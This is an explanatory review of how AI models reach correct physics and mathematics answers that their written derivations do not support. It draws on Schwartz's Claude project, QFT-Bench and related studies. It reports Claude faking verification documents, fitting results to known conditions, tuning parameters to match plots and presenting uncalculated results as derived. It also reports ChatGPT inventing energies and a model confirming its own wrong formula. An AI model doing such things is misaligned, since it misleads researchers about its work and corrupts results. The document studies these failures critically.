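Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its formulas expanded correctly to the known fixed-order result, which is a limit check. Claude kept producing "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. When he objected to one, Claude replied that the document was not a verification and quoted its own statement that the coefficients in Appendix B were "constructed to satisfy" the standard consistency condition.

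Schwartz does not identify the draft in question, but Appendix B of the December draft fits this description. It sets out to calculate the soft function's anomalous dimension directly, without the consistency condition, so that the result can serve as an independent check. The condition requires the value $12C_F + 2\beta_0$, which is $94/3$. The appendix reduces the calculation to one number, $I_0$, which comes from an integral over the directions in which a gluon can fly off. It then gives

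$$I_0 = \frac{12C_F + 2\beta_0}{2C_F + C_A}$$

and multiplies by $2C_F + C_A$ to obtain exactly the required value.

The integral in the appendix cannot produce this number. It contains only angles, because the factors for how strongly quarks and gluons radiate have already been factored out, so its value would be the same however many types of quark take part. But $\beta_0$ depends on the number of types, and the stated value of $I_0$ is $94/17$ for five types and $98/17$ for four.

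The integral is also infinite. The appendix describes the gluon's angle with a variable $t$, and near the direction of two of the jets the integrand grows as $1/|t-\sqrt3|$, so the area under it is infinite on each side of $t=\sqrt3$. According to the appendix, the two infinities cancel, but the integrand is positive on both sides, so they add. In Schwartz's final paper, the anomalous dimension is $2(2C_F+C_A)\ln 3$. The two versions use different conventions, so their sizes are not comparable, but the final one has the form that such an integral should give, a factor for the strength of radiation multiplied by a number that depends only on the angles between the jets.

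The same draft contains a smaller example, involving a universal constant that physicists already knew to be 4. Claude's integral gives $\tfrac12$, and the constant should be twice the integral, so the calculation yields 1. In the appendix, Claude wrote this as "1 × 4" and identified the result with the known value. In the main text, it attributed the extra factor of 4 to a combination of the integral's normalisation and the coefficient it was trying to confirm.

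Appendix B is the experiment's strongest evidence that an answer was chosen to fit something known in advance. It is presented as a direct calculation, but its steps do not yield the answer, which is exactly what the condition requires. The condition can be misused in the same way as a limiting case, though it isn't one, because it gives the model the required answer before any calculation. It is still an inference that the model chose the answer to fit, since nothing published shows how it arrived at the number. The work may not have started with Claude, because Schwartz's rules let him paste in calculations by other models.

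### A factor that equals one

Schwartz later gave Claude a guide to coding a more accurate version of the resummation. Claude couldn't implement it and simplified the formula to

$$\text{NLL} = \text{Singular} \times \text{Sudakov}.$$

"Singular" stands for the logarithmic terms of the fixed-order prediction, and "Sudakov" for a factor that suppresses the spike. When resummation is switched off, the Sudakov factor is 1 and the formula correctly returns the fixed-order terms. Any formula that multiplies those terms by a factor equal to 1 in this limit would do the same. For example, squaring the Sudakov factor would leave the limit unchanged but give a different prediction near the shoulder, where resummation matters. After hours of debugging, Claude wrote that it had "cheated" and that the agreement was trivial.

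This episode comes closest to fitting a limiting case in the strict sense, but Schwartz attributes the error to Claude simplifying the formula based on patterns from other examples. If he is right, the correct limit was a by-product and did not determine Claude's choice of formula.

The December draft contains other limit checks that could hardly have failed. In one, Claude set the hard, jet and soft scales equal, which makes every resummation factor equal to 1, and concluded that the formula had the correct logarithmic coefficients. In another, it divided a curve by its final value so that the curve would run from 0 to 1, then listed both endpoints among the "verification checks". The draft does say that the code enforces these endpoints.

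A table in Schwartz's December draft comes close to a curve drawn freehand between two limits. It compares the fixed-order prediction with values for the finished, resummed distribution in a column headed "Matched (expected)". These are the rows above the shoulder:

| $C$ | Fixed-order prediction | "Matched (expected)" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7525 | 538 | about 120 |
| 0.76 | 239 | about 105 |
| 0.77 | 148 | about 85 |
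| 0.80 | 62 | about 45 |
| 0.85 | 22 | about 15 |

The expected values don't come from the draft's formula, although they start near the level just below the shoulder and fall smoothly, as the theory predicts. With the recommended settings, the resummation is switched off above $C = 0.80$, so the two columns must agree there and the last entry should be 22. Claude labelled the values "illustrative", so a reader who saw the label would not mistake them for a calculation.

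### Results adjusted to suit a plot

Two other episodes involved tuning. When Schwartz questioned a term containing $\ln 3$ that looked wrong, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". Looking further, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

The other concerned the uncertainty band around the final curve. Physicists estimate this uncertainty by varying the arbitrary energy scales and seeing how much the prediction changes. Schwartz told Claude to vary the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude dropped the hard variations as too large, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.

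The December draft also leaves the hard scale fixed in the resummation, although this choice is disclosed and the draft may not contain the plot that Schwartz described. Claude's explanation was that doubling or halving the scale would change the result by about 70%, because NLL accuracy leaves out a piece needed to cancel the dependence on the scale. Yet an earlier section of the draft is supposed to show that this dependence cancels exactly at first order.

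That earlier argument doesn't work either. Let $L = \ln(\mu_H^2/Q^2)$, where $\mu_H$ is the hard scale. The hard function contributes a term $-(2C_F+C_A)\Gamma_0L^2/2$, where $\Gamma_0$ is the universal constant 4, so another part of the formula has to contribute the same term with a plus sign to cancel it. Claude's expressions for that part give $-(2C_F+C_A)\Gamma_0L^2/4$, but the next line gives $+(2C_F+C_A)\Gamma_0L^2/2$ instead, which is what the cancellation requires. A reader who trusted the conclusion would have expected the prediction to be much less sensitive to the hard scale than it was.

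### How much the episodes establish

The three parts of the definition separate the episodes as follows:

| Episode | What the result agreed with | Do the steps yield it? | Presented as calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln 3$ term | A plot | No | Yes |
| Factorization formula | A related physical system | No | Yes |
| Verification documents | A consistency condition | No | Yes |
| Linear soft contribution | Not identified | No | Stated as fact |
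| Singular × Sudakov | The fixed-order limit | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty band | The expected look of a plot | No | Yes |

The last two columns vary little. Schwartz repeatedly documented that Claude presented results it had not calculated, but only the verification documents and the Sudakov formula involve agreement with a condition or limit known in advance. The record does not establish in either case that this agreement was the reason for the choice.

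Claude's admissions can't settle the matter, because it made them after Schwartz had challenged it, and he warns that under sustained pressure the model would give him the answer he seemed to want. A reply such as "I cheated" could be accurate, or Claude could have written it because Schwartz was plainly dissatisfied. The errors are better evidence because another physicist can check them without relying on Claude's account of its motives.

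The experiment also covers only one project with one model, which newer versions have since replaced. Schwartz chose which exchanges to quote, and the company that makes the model published his account. The account is not flattering to Claude, though, and the posted draft contains problems that it does not mention. Schwartz judges the final paper a valuable contribution and estimates that Claude sped up his research tenfold. He also points out that he would have had to check every step of a student's first project.

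Limit checks found real errors once Schwartz specified them. Claude could not identify which checks to make, so Schwartz took it through the standard ones, including fixed-order limits and independence of the arbitrary scale. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code and took Claude only about five minutes. The December draft appears to satisfy the same kinds of condition. The checks became informative when Claude calculated both sides of the comparison instead of writing down the result needed to pass.

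Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations as well. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he found a few cases where all three had missed the same terms. He also gave Claude a standing instruction not to use phrases such as "for consistency" to skip steps, and to either show the calculation or say "I don't know".

### The Bethe Ansatz study

In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) had a more reliable way to catch wrong formulas. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro three models of spin chains, which are rows of tiny magnets that each point up or down. A flipped magnet moves along the row like a particle. The Bethe Ansatz is a trial form for the quantum state of many such particles. When it works, it leads to equations whose solutions give the exact energies of the chain. One of the three models is closely related to a famous chain, but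 nobody had published solutions for any of them, so ChatGPT could not have just recalled the answers.

ChatGPT solved all three, with corrections along the way, and found a structure in the hardest model that surprised the researchers. But it sometimes worked out the equations for two particles and extended them to any number without checking that the extension was valid. In a chain with two kinds of particle, the simple form of the Ansatz can fail for larger numbers of particles, and the solution then needs a second layer of equations, called a nested Bethe Ansatz. When the researchers showed ChatGPT that its energies disagreed with the numerical values, it identified the mistake and switched to the nested version without further instruction.

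The faulty equations were right in a special case and wrong beyond it, as a formula reconstructed from limits would be. But ChatGPT had calculated the two-particle case instead of remembering it, so it had generalised from a solved example without justification. The gluon formula also began as a generalisation, but its authors labelled it a conjecture.

The numerical test was an interior check because it compared the equations with energies in cases that the two-particle calculation did not cover. For a short chain, a computer can find every energy directly by exact diagonalization. Pozsgay and Vona report that wrong equations almost always give wrong energies, so checking a few randomly chosen solutions is usually enough to expose a mistake.

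At first the researchers let ChatGPT make this comparison itself. It wrote and ran suitable programs, but in some runs it then reported energies that did not exist in the spectrum. This happened only when the derivation contained a mistake, which correct numbers would have revealed. The researchers don't say how many runs were affected, so the pattern could rest on a handful of cases. After seeing it, they did the exact diagonalization with a separate program every time. Like Claude's verification documents, the invented energies showed agreement where a real comparison would have failed.

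Pozsgay and Vona also found the opposite case, where some intermediate formulas were wrong but the final ones were right. When this happens, either another error compensated for the wrong formula or the correct result came from a different source. That source could be memory or a known limit, but ChatGPT could also have found the correct formula in reasoning it did not show, or by testing candidates with its programs, and then made a slip when it wrote up the solution.

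### Other accounts from 2026

Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, supervised Claude models over 12 working days as they wrote a cosmology program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Its results agree with those of an established program to about 1% or better. Nguyen recorded 15 occasions that called for supervision, and the model resolved ten of them without help. A short online summary of the study, The Brief's *Can an AI physicist write correct code without understanding the physics?* (2026), describes one of the failures as a "fudge-factor correction" that passed every test but had no physical meaning. This suggests that even numerical tests can fail to detect a fitted answer if the model can adjust its code until they pass. However, this case involves software fitted to reference values rather than a formula fitted to limits.

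*The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes a similar false verification in mathematics. The model presented an incorrect formula with complete confidence, then confirmed it when the researchers asked for verification. This shows that a model's check of its own work can fail, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the formula.

Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists behind the gluon formula, had a much better experience. According to OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), he gave GPT-5 Pro an equation for a black hole's response to tides, and after about 18 minutes it returned the same hidden symmetries he had recently spent months deriving. Lupsasca later joined OpenAI, which published the account. It reports a correct answer but not the steps, so readers can't tell whether the model derived the symmetries or reached them some other way.

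Models do not always guess when they lack an answer. In his blog post *Code* (May 2026), the physicist Jacques Distler described his first trials of Claude Opus 4.7. He was only moderately impressed by its physics. He was most impressed by its reply to a question about nilpotent orbits, a topic in abstract algebra. The model wrote that it didn't know and that it could waste his time by guessing.

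## Correct physics answers that the written steps do not produce

The accounts of real calculations come from a handful of projects, so they can't show how often a model reaches a correct answer that its written steps don't produce. Liu and colleagues counted such cases across 39 models using QFT-Bench, their set of 75 quantum field theory problems published in October 2026. Their count can show that the steps fail to justify an answer, but not where the answer came from.

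### The benchmark and its judge

The problems range from hard graduate exercises to early research topics. Liu and colleagues wrote some from scratch and adapted others from textbooks and course materials, changing them to stop models from retrieving the answers. Each problem asks for an explicit formula. A computer algebra program compares the model's formula with the reference answer, and if it can't confirm that they are equivalent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 decides. The program confirmed only 68% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and Claude accepted the rest, for a score of 100%. Twelve models scored above 95%. Two of Meta's Llama models had the lowest score, 41%.

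To judge derivational support, Claude Opus 5 also sees the reference solution, and it labels each response supported, unsupported or insufficient. Its instructions give four examples of an unsupported answer:

- two errors in the derivation cancel each other;
- the model changes a sign or factor by bare assertion to match a known result;
- the model replaces a value it calculated with one quoted from the literature or from experiment;
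- the model derives one result and presents a different one as its answer.

A bare answer, or a recalled formula with almost no working, counts as insufficient, but the judge must accept skipped steps if they involve no contradiction.

These patterns suggest that the answers arise in different ways. In Schwartz's draft, Claude wrote "1 × 4", changing a factor to match a known result. But two errors can cancel by chance, even if the model has no known result to match. Liu and colleagues publish one combined rate, so readers can't tell how many cases of each kind there were.

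### How often the support was missing

Liu and colleagues calculate the share of each model's correct answers that its written steps do not support. This share averages 7.2% over the 39 models. It is roughly 20% to 40% for the Llama models, while the steps of several of the strongest models support nearly all their correct answers. If 7.2% is the plain mean over models, the four Llama models account for a large part of it, and the other 35 average between 3% and 6%. The rates can also be based on few answers. Llama-3.1 answered 31 problems correctly, so a rate of 20% to 40% would mean only about 6 to 12 unsupported answers.

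Within each family of models, the rate falls roughly in a straight line as capability rises. This doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models are less inclined to write down an answer they haven't derived. Suppose a model's derivation breaks down on a fraction $p$ of the problems, and in a fraction $r$ of those cases it writes the correct answer anyway. If it always answers correctly when the derivation holds, its accuracy is $1-p+pr$ and its rate of unsupported answers is

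$$\frac{pr}{1-p+pr}.$$

Two models that both have $r = 20\%$ are equally likely to produce the right answer after a failed derivation. If one model's derivations fail on 5% of the problems, its accuracy is 96% and its rate is 1%. If the other's fail on 60%, its accuracy is 52% and its rate is 23%. These figures resemble the spread on QFT-Bench, but they differ only because the weaker model's derivations fail more often. The trend could therefore be due entirely to better calculation.

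Liu and colleagues report consistently higher rates for Llama models than for Qwen models, even though Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3 have similar accuracies (47% and 49%), so the difference between families needs an explanation other than accuracy. In the simple model above, this means that Llama's derivations fail more often, but that it also reaches the correct answer more often when they do. Llama might have memorised more standard results, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

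The trend may not hold in other subjects either. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from small models on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. By its own scoring, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, and a relatively strong model had the highest rate.

### A central charge that contradicts the algebra

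Liu and colleagues print unsupported responses, including one from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The problem concerns a two-dimensional theory with two anticommuting fields, whose weights, $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, describe how they respond to a change of scale. The task is to find the central charge $c$, which roughly measures how many independent quantities can fluctuate in the theory. Physicists find $c$ by multiplying the theory's energy-momentum tensor $T$ at a point $z$ by $T$ at a point $w$. As the points approach each other, the product contains the term $\frac{c/2}{(z-w)^4}$, and its coefficient gives $c$.

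Opus 4.6's working arrives at

$$\frac{c}{2} = -\left[-\lambda^2 - (\lambda-1)^2 + 2\lambda(\lambda-1)\right].$$

The right-hand side, $[\lambda-(\lambda-1)]^2$, equals 1, so this line implies $c = 2$ for every $\lambda$. The response continues "After careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and then gives $c = -12\lambda^2 + 12\lambda - 2$. This is correct and equals the reference solution's $1 - 3(2\lambda-1)^2$.

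Sign tracking can't repair the line. Whatever signs we give its three terms, the coefficient of $\lambda^2$ is never larger than $1+1+2=4$ in size, and the correct expression for $c/2$ needs $-6$. The line is also missing a factor of 2. Since $T$ is a sum of two terms, the product of two $T$s contains two squares and two cross terms. The squares contribute $-\lambda^2$ and $-(1-\lambda)^2$, and each cross term contributes $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Adding them gives

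$$\frac{c}{2} = -\lambda^2 - (1-\lambda)^2 + 4\lambda(1-\lambda) = -6\lambda^2 + 6\lambda - 1.$$

Opus 4.6 wrote a cross term that was half the correct size and had the wrong sign relative to the squares. It then reversed the sign of the whole expression, and it corrected none of this before stating the answer.

The correct formula therefore did not come from the displayed line. The mention of references suggests that the model recalled the formula, although models can write such phrases without drawing on a particular reference. Opus 4.6 could also have done the calculation properly in reasoning that the paper doesn't print.

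### How two remembered values could supply the formula

The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.6 recalled the whole formula. *A Collection of Exercises in Two-Dimensional Physics, Part 1* gives the central charge as $-2(6j^2-6j+1)$, where $j$ stands for $\lambda$, which expands to exactly what Opus 4.6 wrote. But a model that remembered much less could also have written it. The following argument illustrates how, and is not a finding about Opus 4.6.

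The tensor $T$ is linear in $\lambda$, so the central charge, which comes from a product of two $T$s, is at most quadratic. Swapping the names of the two fields replaces $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$, and renaming the fields can't change the central charge. Any quadratic with this symmetry has the form

$$c = A + B(2\lambda-1)^2,$$

which leaves two unknown numbers. *Introduction to Superstring Theory* singles out two special cases that fix them. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$ the fields describe an ordinary fermion with $c = 1$, so $A = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$ they are the "ghosts" of string theory, auxiliary fields that appear when physicists quantise the string, and $c = -26$. This gives $1 + 9B = -26$, so $B = -3$ and

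$$c = 1 - 3(2\lambda-1)^2.$$

The value $-26$ is easy to remember because it is why physicists study the simplest string theory in 26 spacetime dimensions. *Lectures on Conformal Field Theory* (2015) explains that the total central charge must vanish and that each dimension contributes 1.

The values $\tfrac12$ and 2 are special parameter values, which are limiting cases only in a broad sense. Unlike the limits of the oscillator, they fix the formula, because the form of the ansatz follows from the question itself. A third remembered value could serve as a check. The same lectures give $c = 11$ for a pair of commuting fields with $\lambda = \tfrac32$. Making the fields commute reverses the sign of the central charge, so the formula should give $-11$ at $\lambda = \tfrac32$, and it does.

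If Opus 4.6 had written out this argument, a reader who accepted the two values could have followed it to the answer, although the question asked for the product of two tensors. A model could have written the response that Opus 4.6 gave after either silently fitting the formula or recalling it whole, and the trace doesn't show which.

### A corrected entry in the Kac determinant

Liu and colleagues print a response from Llama-4-Maverick in which the unsupported step occurs in the middle of the calculation. The task is to find the level-2 Kac determinant, the determinant of a two-by-two matrix of inner products between states in a conformal field theory. The determinant depends on the central charge $c$ and a number $h$ that labels the states.

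Llama-4 calculated one entry of the matrix as $28h^2 + 8h$. It then wrote $4h(2h+1)$ in the matrix and said that it had "simplified" the entry, but $4h(2h+1)$ is $8h^2 + 4h$, a different expression. The new entry is the correct one, and the correct determinant follows from it:

$$2h(16h^2 + 2ch - 10h + c).$$

The entry that Llama-4 had calculated would have led to $2h(56h^2 + 7ch - 2h + 2c)$ instead.

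Only one entry here lacks support, and a reader who recalculates it can accept the rest. The entry is a standard result, so Llama-4 may well have memorised it, and there is no sign in the trace that it used a limit. Liu and colleagues also suggest that answers of this kind may be memorised, but they did not test the models for memorisation.

### What the rate leaves out

The most obvious weakness is the judge, Opus 5, which is also one of the 39 models under test. It disagreed with the human experts on 27% of the responses they checked, nearly four times the 7.2% rate of unsupported answers that the benchmark reports. GPT-5.6 did slightly worse as a judge, disagreeing on 33%. Liu and colleagues don't say which way the disagreements went, which could greatly change the estimate. For example, if the judge caught every unsupported answer but also wrongly flagged 5% of the supported ones, a measured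 rate of 7.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 2%.

The judge could also miss unsupported answers. On engineering problems, *EngTrace* (2025) combined arithmetic checks with an AI judge and found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers. If Opus 5 caught the same share of unsupported answers and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 20%. Undercounting seems more likely than overcounting, at least for the strongest models, because their rates are so close to zero that the judge can't be wrongly flagging many of their answers.

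Evidence from other subjects doesn't settle how far to trust the judge. The method follows *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which found substantial agreement between its judge and other AI judges on 16 responses, but only fair agreement in a small check by people. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed closely about whether a model's answer to a question about an image matched its reasoning. Following a calculation in quantum field theory is harder, and *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that the best judge depends on the task.

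The way Liu and colleagues treat answers without working also lowers the rate. They don't count responses with insufficient derivation as unsupported, but their definition of the rate still includes the correct ones in the denominator. If a model gives 60 correct answers, 10 of them with no working and 5 with working that doesn't support them, its reported rate would be 5 out of 60, or 8%, although a quarter of its correct answers lack support.

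A longer response can also leave out much of the derivation. One QFT-Bench problem asks for the probability that an electron and a positron scatter off each other at a given angle (Bhabha scattering). The reference solution works out the central quantity, the squared amplitude, over several lines. In the printed part of its response, Opus 5 writes it in one step as $2e^4(A + B + I)$, where $e$ is the electron's charge. The terms $A = (t^2+u^2)/s^2$ and $B = (s^2+u^2)/t^2$ each come from one Feynman diagram, and $I = 2u^2/(st)$ comes from interference between the two. $s$, $t$ and $u$ depend on the energy and the scattering angle. Opus 5 ends with two limit checks, which confirm that one part of the formula matches the known result for muon production and that the probability has the expected peak at small angles. Neither check tests the interference term, because the muon result doesn't include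 it and the other terms are much larger at small angles. A formula without that term would pass both checks but be 22% too high at 90 degrees.

The formula is correct, and Opus 5 may have done the full calculation in reasoning that the paper omits. But if a model wrote the same lines from memory, a judge following the instructions would not class the skipped step as unsupported, because nothing in the text contradicts it.

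The rate also excludes wrong answers. This matters most for reconstruction from limits, because a formula fitted to a few limits is often wrong between them, and QFT-Bench would then count it as an error instead of an unsupported answer. Liu and colleagues sort the errors into four categories. In one of them, "strong-prior" errors, a model uses a familiar result in place of the one the problem calls for. Another category, conceptual errors, includes results that a model asserts or fabricates without a real calculation, as well as wrong formulas and missing diagrams. Conceptual errors make up 23% of the failures in the higher-scoring half of the models and 47% in the rest, but the paper doesn't report how many involved an invented result.

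Whether an answer is marked right or wrong also depends on the reference solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or unphysical. If the reference answer is wrong, a sound derivation is marked as an error. Liu and colleagues checked that their own reference solutions follow from the stated assumptions.

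The 7.2% figure is not an estimate of how often models reconstruct formulas, because it includes cancelling errors and recalled entries, neither of which involves limits, and leaves out every reconstructed formula that was wrong.

### The premise-removal study of 2024

In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) studied what models do when they already know the formula they have to reach. They took 60 derivations from Wikipedia, rewrote them with about one operation per step, and extracted 218 shorter derivations. Each prompt gave some premises and a goal equation, and the model had to write the equations in between.

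In one example, Meadows and colleagues gave a model the premises $q(a) = e^a$ and $G(a) = -e^a + \frac{d}{da}q(a)$ and asked it to obtain $e^{G(a)} = 1$. The derivative of $e^a$ is $e^a$, so $G$ is zero and $e^{G(a)} = 1$. They then deleted premises, starting from the end of the list. Without the definition of $G$, a model has to recall or invent one, and any definition that makes $G$ zero gives the requested result.

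The scored test used derivations with at least three premises, so at least one was left when the researchers deleted two. They marked 300 derivations by hand. GPT-4's accuracy was 83% with all the premises, 73% with one missing and 57% with two missing.

Meadows and colleagues report that the models, GPT-4 in particular, often worked backwards from the goal and invented steps to reach it. In one problem, the premise gave the spread of a particle's momentum, $\sigma_p^2$, as an integral, and the goal was $\sigma_p^2 = \langle g|g\rangle$. GPT-4 set $\langle g|$ equal to the whole integral and $|g\rangle$ equal to 1, so that their product equaled $\sigma_p^2$. But in quantum mechanics $\langle g|$ and $|g\rangle$ represent the same state, so GPT-4 could not validly choose them independently.

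In another case, GPT-4 had to derive Gauss's law, which relates the electric field at each point to the charge density there. It started from two equal integrals over a volume, divided both by the volume and dropped the integral signs. That step is valid only if the quantities being integrated are constant throughout space, but the law holds much more generally. As in the QFT-Bench traces, the last line was correct but the steps didn't justify it.

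The markers were checking whether the mathematics was coherent, so the fall from 83% to 57% does not measure how often GPT-4 worked backwards. They were lenient when GPT-4 skipped steps or neglected the physics, and they even accepted a velocity derivation that it had reverse-engineered from the goal. Some failures were errors in substituting one expression into another. Meadows and colleagues call reverse-engineering prevalent and "perhaps the core mechanism" behind the models' derivations, but they don't report how often it occurred.

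Working backwards can be legitimate, as Planck's derivation of his radiation law shows. It is a fault when the only justification for a step is that the goal requires it. The definitions of $\langle g|$ and $|g\rangle$ have this fault, and so does the value of $I_0$ in Schwartz's December draft. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the study provides evidence only about such unjustified steps, not about how a model chooses a formula when nobody has told it the answer.

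The models in the study (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several much smaller systems) are also long superseded. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 57% on QFT-Bench, and the best models now score close to 100%, so the percentages from 2024 are a poor guide to current systems.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) describes a related test of newer models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one made physically impossible by changing a given value or assumption. The initial prompts didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, but they allowed the model to answer "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies, or 13%. A "solved" reply to such a problem can't rest on a sound derivation, though it could come from an ordinary mistake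 as easily as from a guess. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, offering them the answer "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

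## Where the unsupported answer comes from

When a model's written steps do not yield its correct answer, the model may have recalled the answer whole from its training data or inferred it from a few special cases. It may also have worked backwards, choosing steps to reach a target answer that it took from the prompt, remembered or guessed. Or it may have calculated the answer properly in reasoning that it doesn't show.

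With only a transcript, readers often can't tell which of these possibilities is correct, as with Opus 4.6's central charge. Researchers have therefore asked models to answer without any reasoning, planted hints in prompts, and traced the computation inside a model. Most of this work concerns mathematics or multiple-choice questions rather than physics.

### Recall and "miracle steps"

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a small model reaches correct answers through invalid reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on about 9,000 mathematics problems, scoring only the final answer. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer, and four human annotators checked the solutions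 and refined the list. It has six kinds of false positive:

| Kind | What the model does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$, which happens to be true | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that gives the right number, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and asserts a general rule, which happens to hold | 21 |
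| Miracle steps | Writes the correct expression after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that cannot affect the answer, such as a wrong sign before taking an absolute value | 15 |

Most of these flaws tell us little about where the answer came from. A solution that divides by $x$ without checking that it is nonzero may still be the calculation that produced the answer. A miracle step is more informative because the lines before it lead to a different answer. In one example, the model solved a wrong equation, obtained $x=-827$ and wrote the correct value, $x=73$, on the next line. Llama-4's Kac determinant contains the same kind of jump.

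To test whether the model could produce such answers without the reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it output only a final answer. They collected its 64 top candidate answers for each problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as the model writes. The candidates included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

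Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation probably contributes to the unsupported answers. The competition problems were not easy for this model, which solved fewer than 20% of the harder ones on a single attempt even with reasoning. Blind guessing can't explain much, because answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But the researchers call the link correlational, and accept that simple problems, guessable answers or rough heuristics may play a part too. The sample is also small. If the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps the annotators labelled, a few different outcomes would change it noticeably.

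Some of the candidates look more like guesses from a heuristic than memorised answers. In one AIME problem, two players take turns to remove one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The answer is the number of stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. This is 809, because the second player wins for two sizes in every five. The model's candidates included 506 (a quarter of 2,024), 1,012 (a half) and 1,518 (three-quarters), as well as 675 (about a third) and 1,350 (about two-thirds). The model seems to have guessed that the answer was a simple fraction of 2,024 and tried several. It may have memorised 809, but it could also have guessed it the same way.

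The paper's main example has a similar ambiguity. The problem asks for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model tried $f(n)=n$ with $g(n)=n$, then $f(n)=n+1$ with $g(n)=n$, and rejected both. It then wrote the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, with no derivation. Mang and colleagues class this as a miracle step. The model could have recalled the pair, but it could also have guessed it, since the pair is one of the simplest it had not yet tried.

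They also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. On each of these, the small model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid reasoning. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates cover all six kinds of flaw. They are not estimates for ordinary problems, because the problems were chosen for having produced false positives before. The models may also have done some of the missing reasoning without showing it. The annotators found many of o4-mini's replies too short to assess fully, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) points out that OpenAI had never shown its models' reasoning traces. Newer models have since replaced all four.

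### Training against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues then trained the small model again, replacing the reward for a correct final answer with a score for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and another small model scored each solution against it. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, with Gemini judging validity. Cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed solutions leaving more room for mistakes.

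The human labels show a smaller improvement. Annotators checked correct answers from both versions of the model and found 152 false positives among 403 answers after the original training and 153 among 457 after the rubric training. The number of valid solutions rose from 251 to 304.

The 71% figure comes from an automatic classification, which excludes any solution Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Gemini was also a strict judge. Of the 388 solutions it flagged as false positives in the comparison with human labels, the annotators considered 93 valid.

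Even a real drop in miracle steps would not show that the model relied less on memory, because it could have learned to write valid arguments for answers it still recalled.

### Conclusions drawn from special cases

Of the six kinds, inductive overgeneralisation is the closest to reconstruction from limits, because the model settles on a general result that agrees with a few cases. One of the 32 selected problems asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found that a key quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and asserted without proof that it repeats. One match does not establish a repeating pattern, although this quantity does repeat. Row $n$ adds up to $2^n - n$. The last digit of $2^n$ repeats every 4 rows and that of $n$ every 10, so the last digit of the sum repeats every 20.

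*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured this habit directly. International Mathematical Olympiad medallists wrote the 200 test problems for its benchmark, IneqMath, so models are less likely to have recalled the answers. Each problem requires either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, chosen from $\le$, $\ge$, $=$, $<$, $>$ and "none of the above".

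In one relation problem, GPT-4.1 had to compare

$$\frac{a+\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt[3]{abc}}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt[3]{a\cdot\frac{a+b}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b+c}{3}}$$

for all positive $a$, $b$ and $c$. It set all three variables to 1 and found that the two sides were equal, which rules out $<$ and $>$. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=16$, the left side is 2.33 and the right side 2.60, which rules out $=$ and $\ge$. After more tests of this kind it answered $\le$, which is correct. No number of such tests could exclude "none of the above", because the inequality might reverse at values that GPT-4.1 had not tried.

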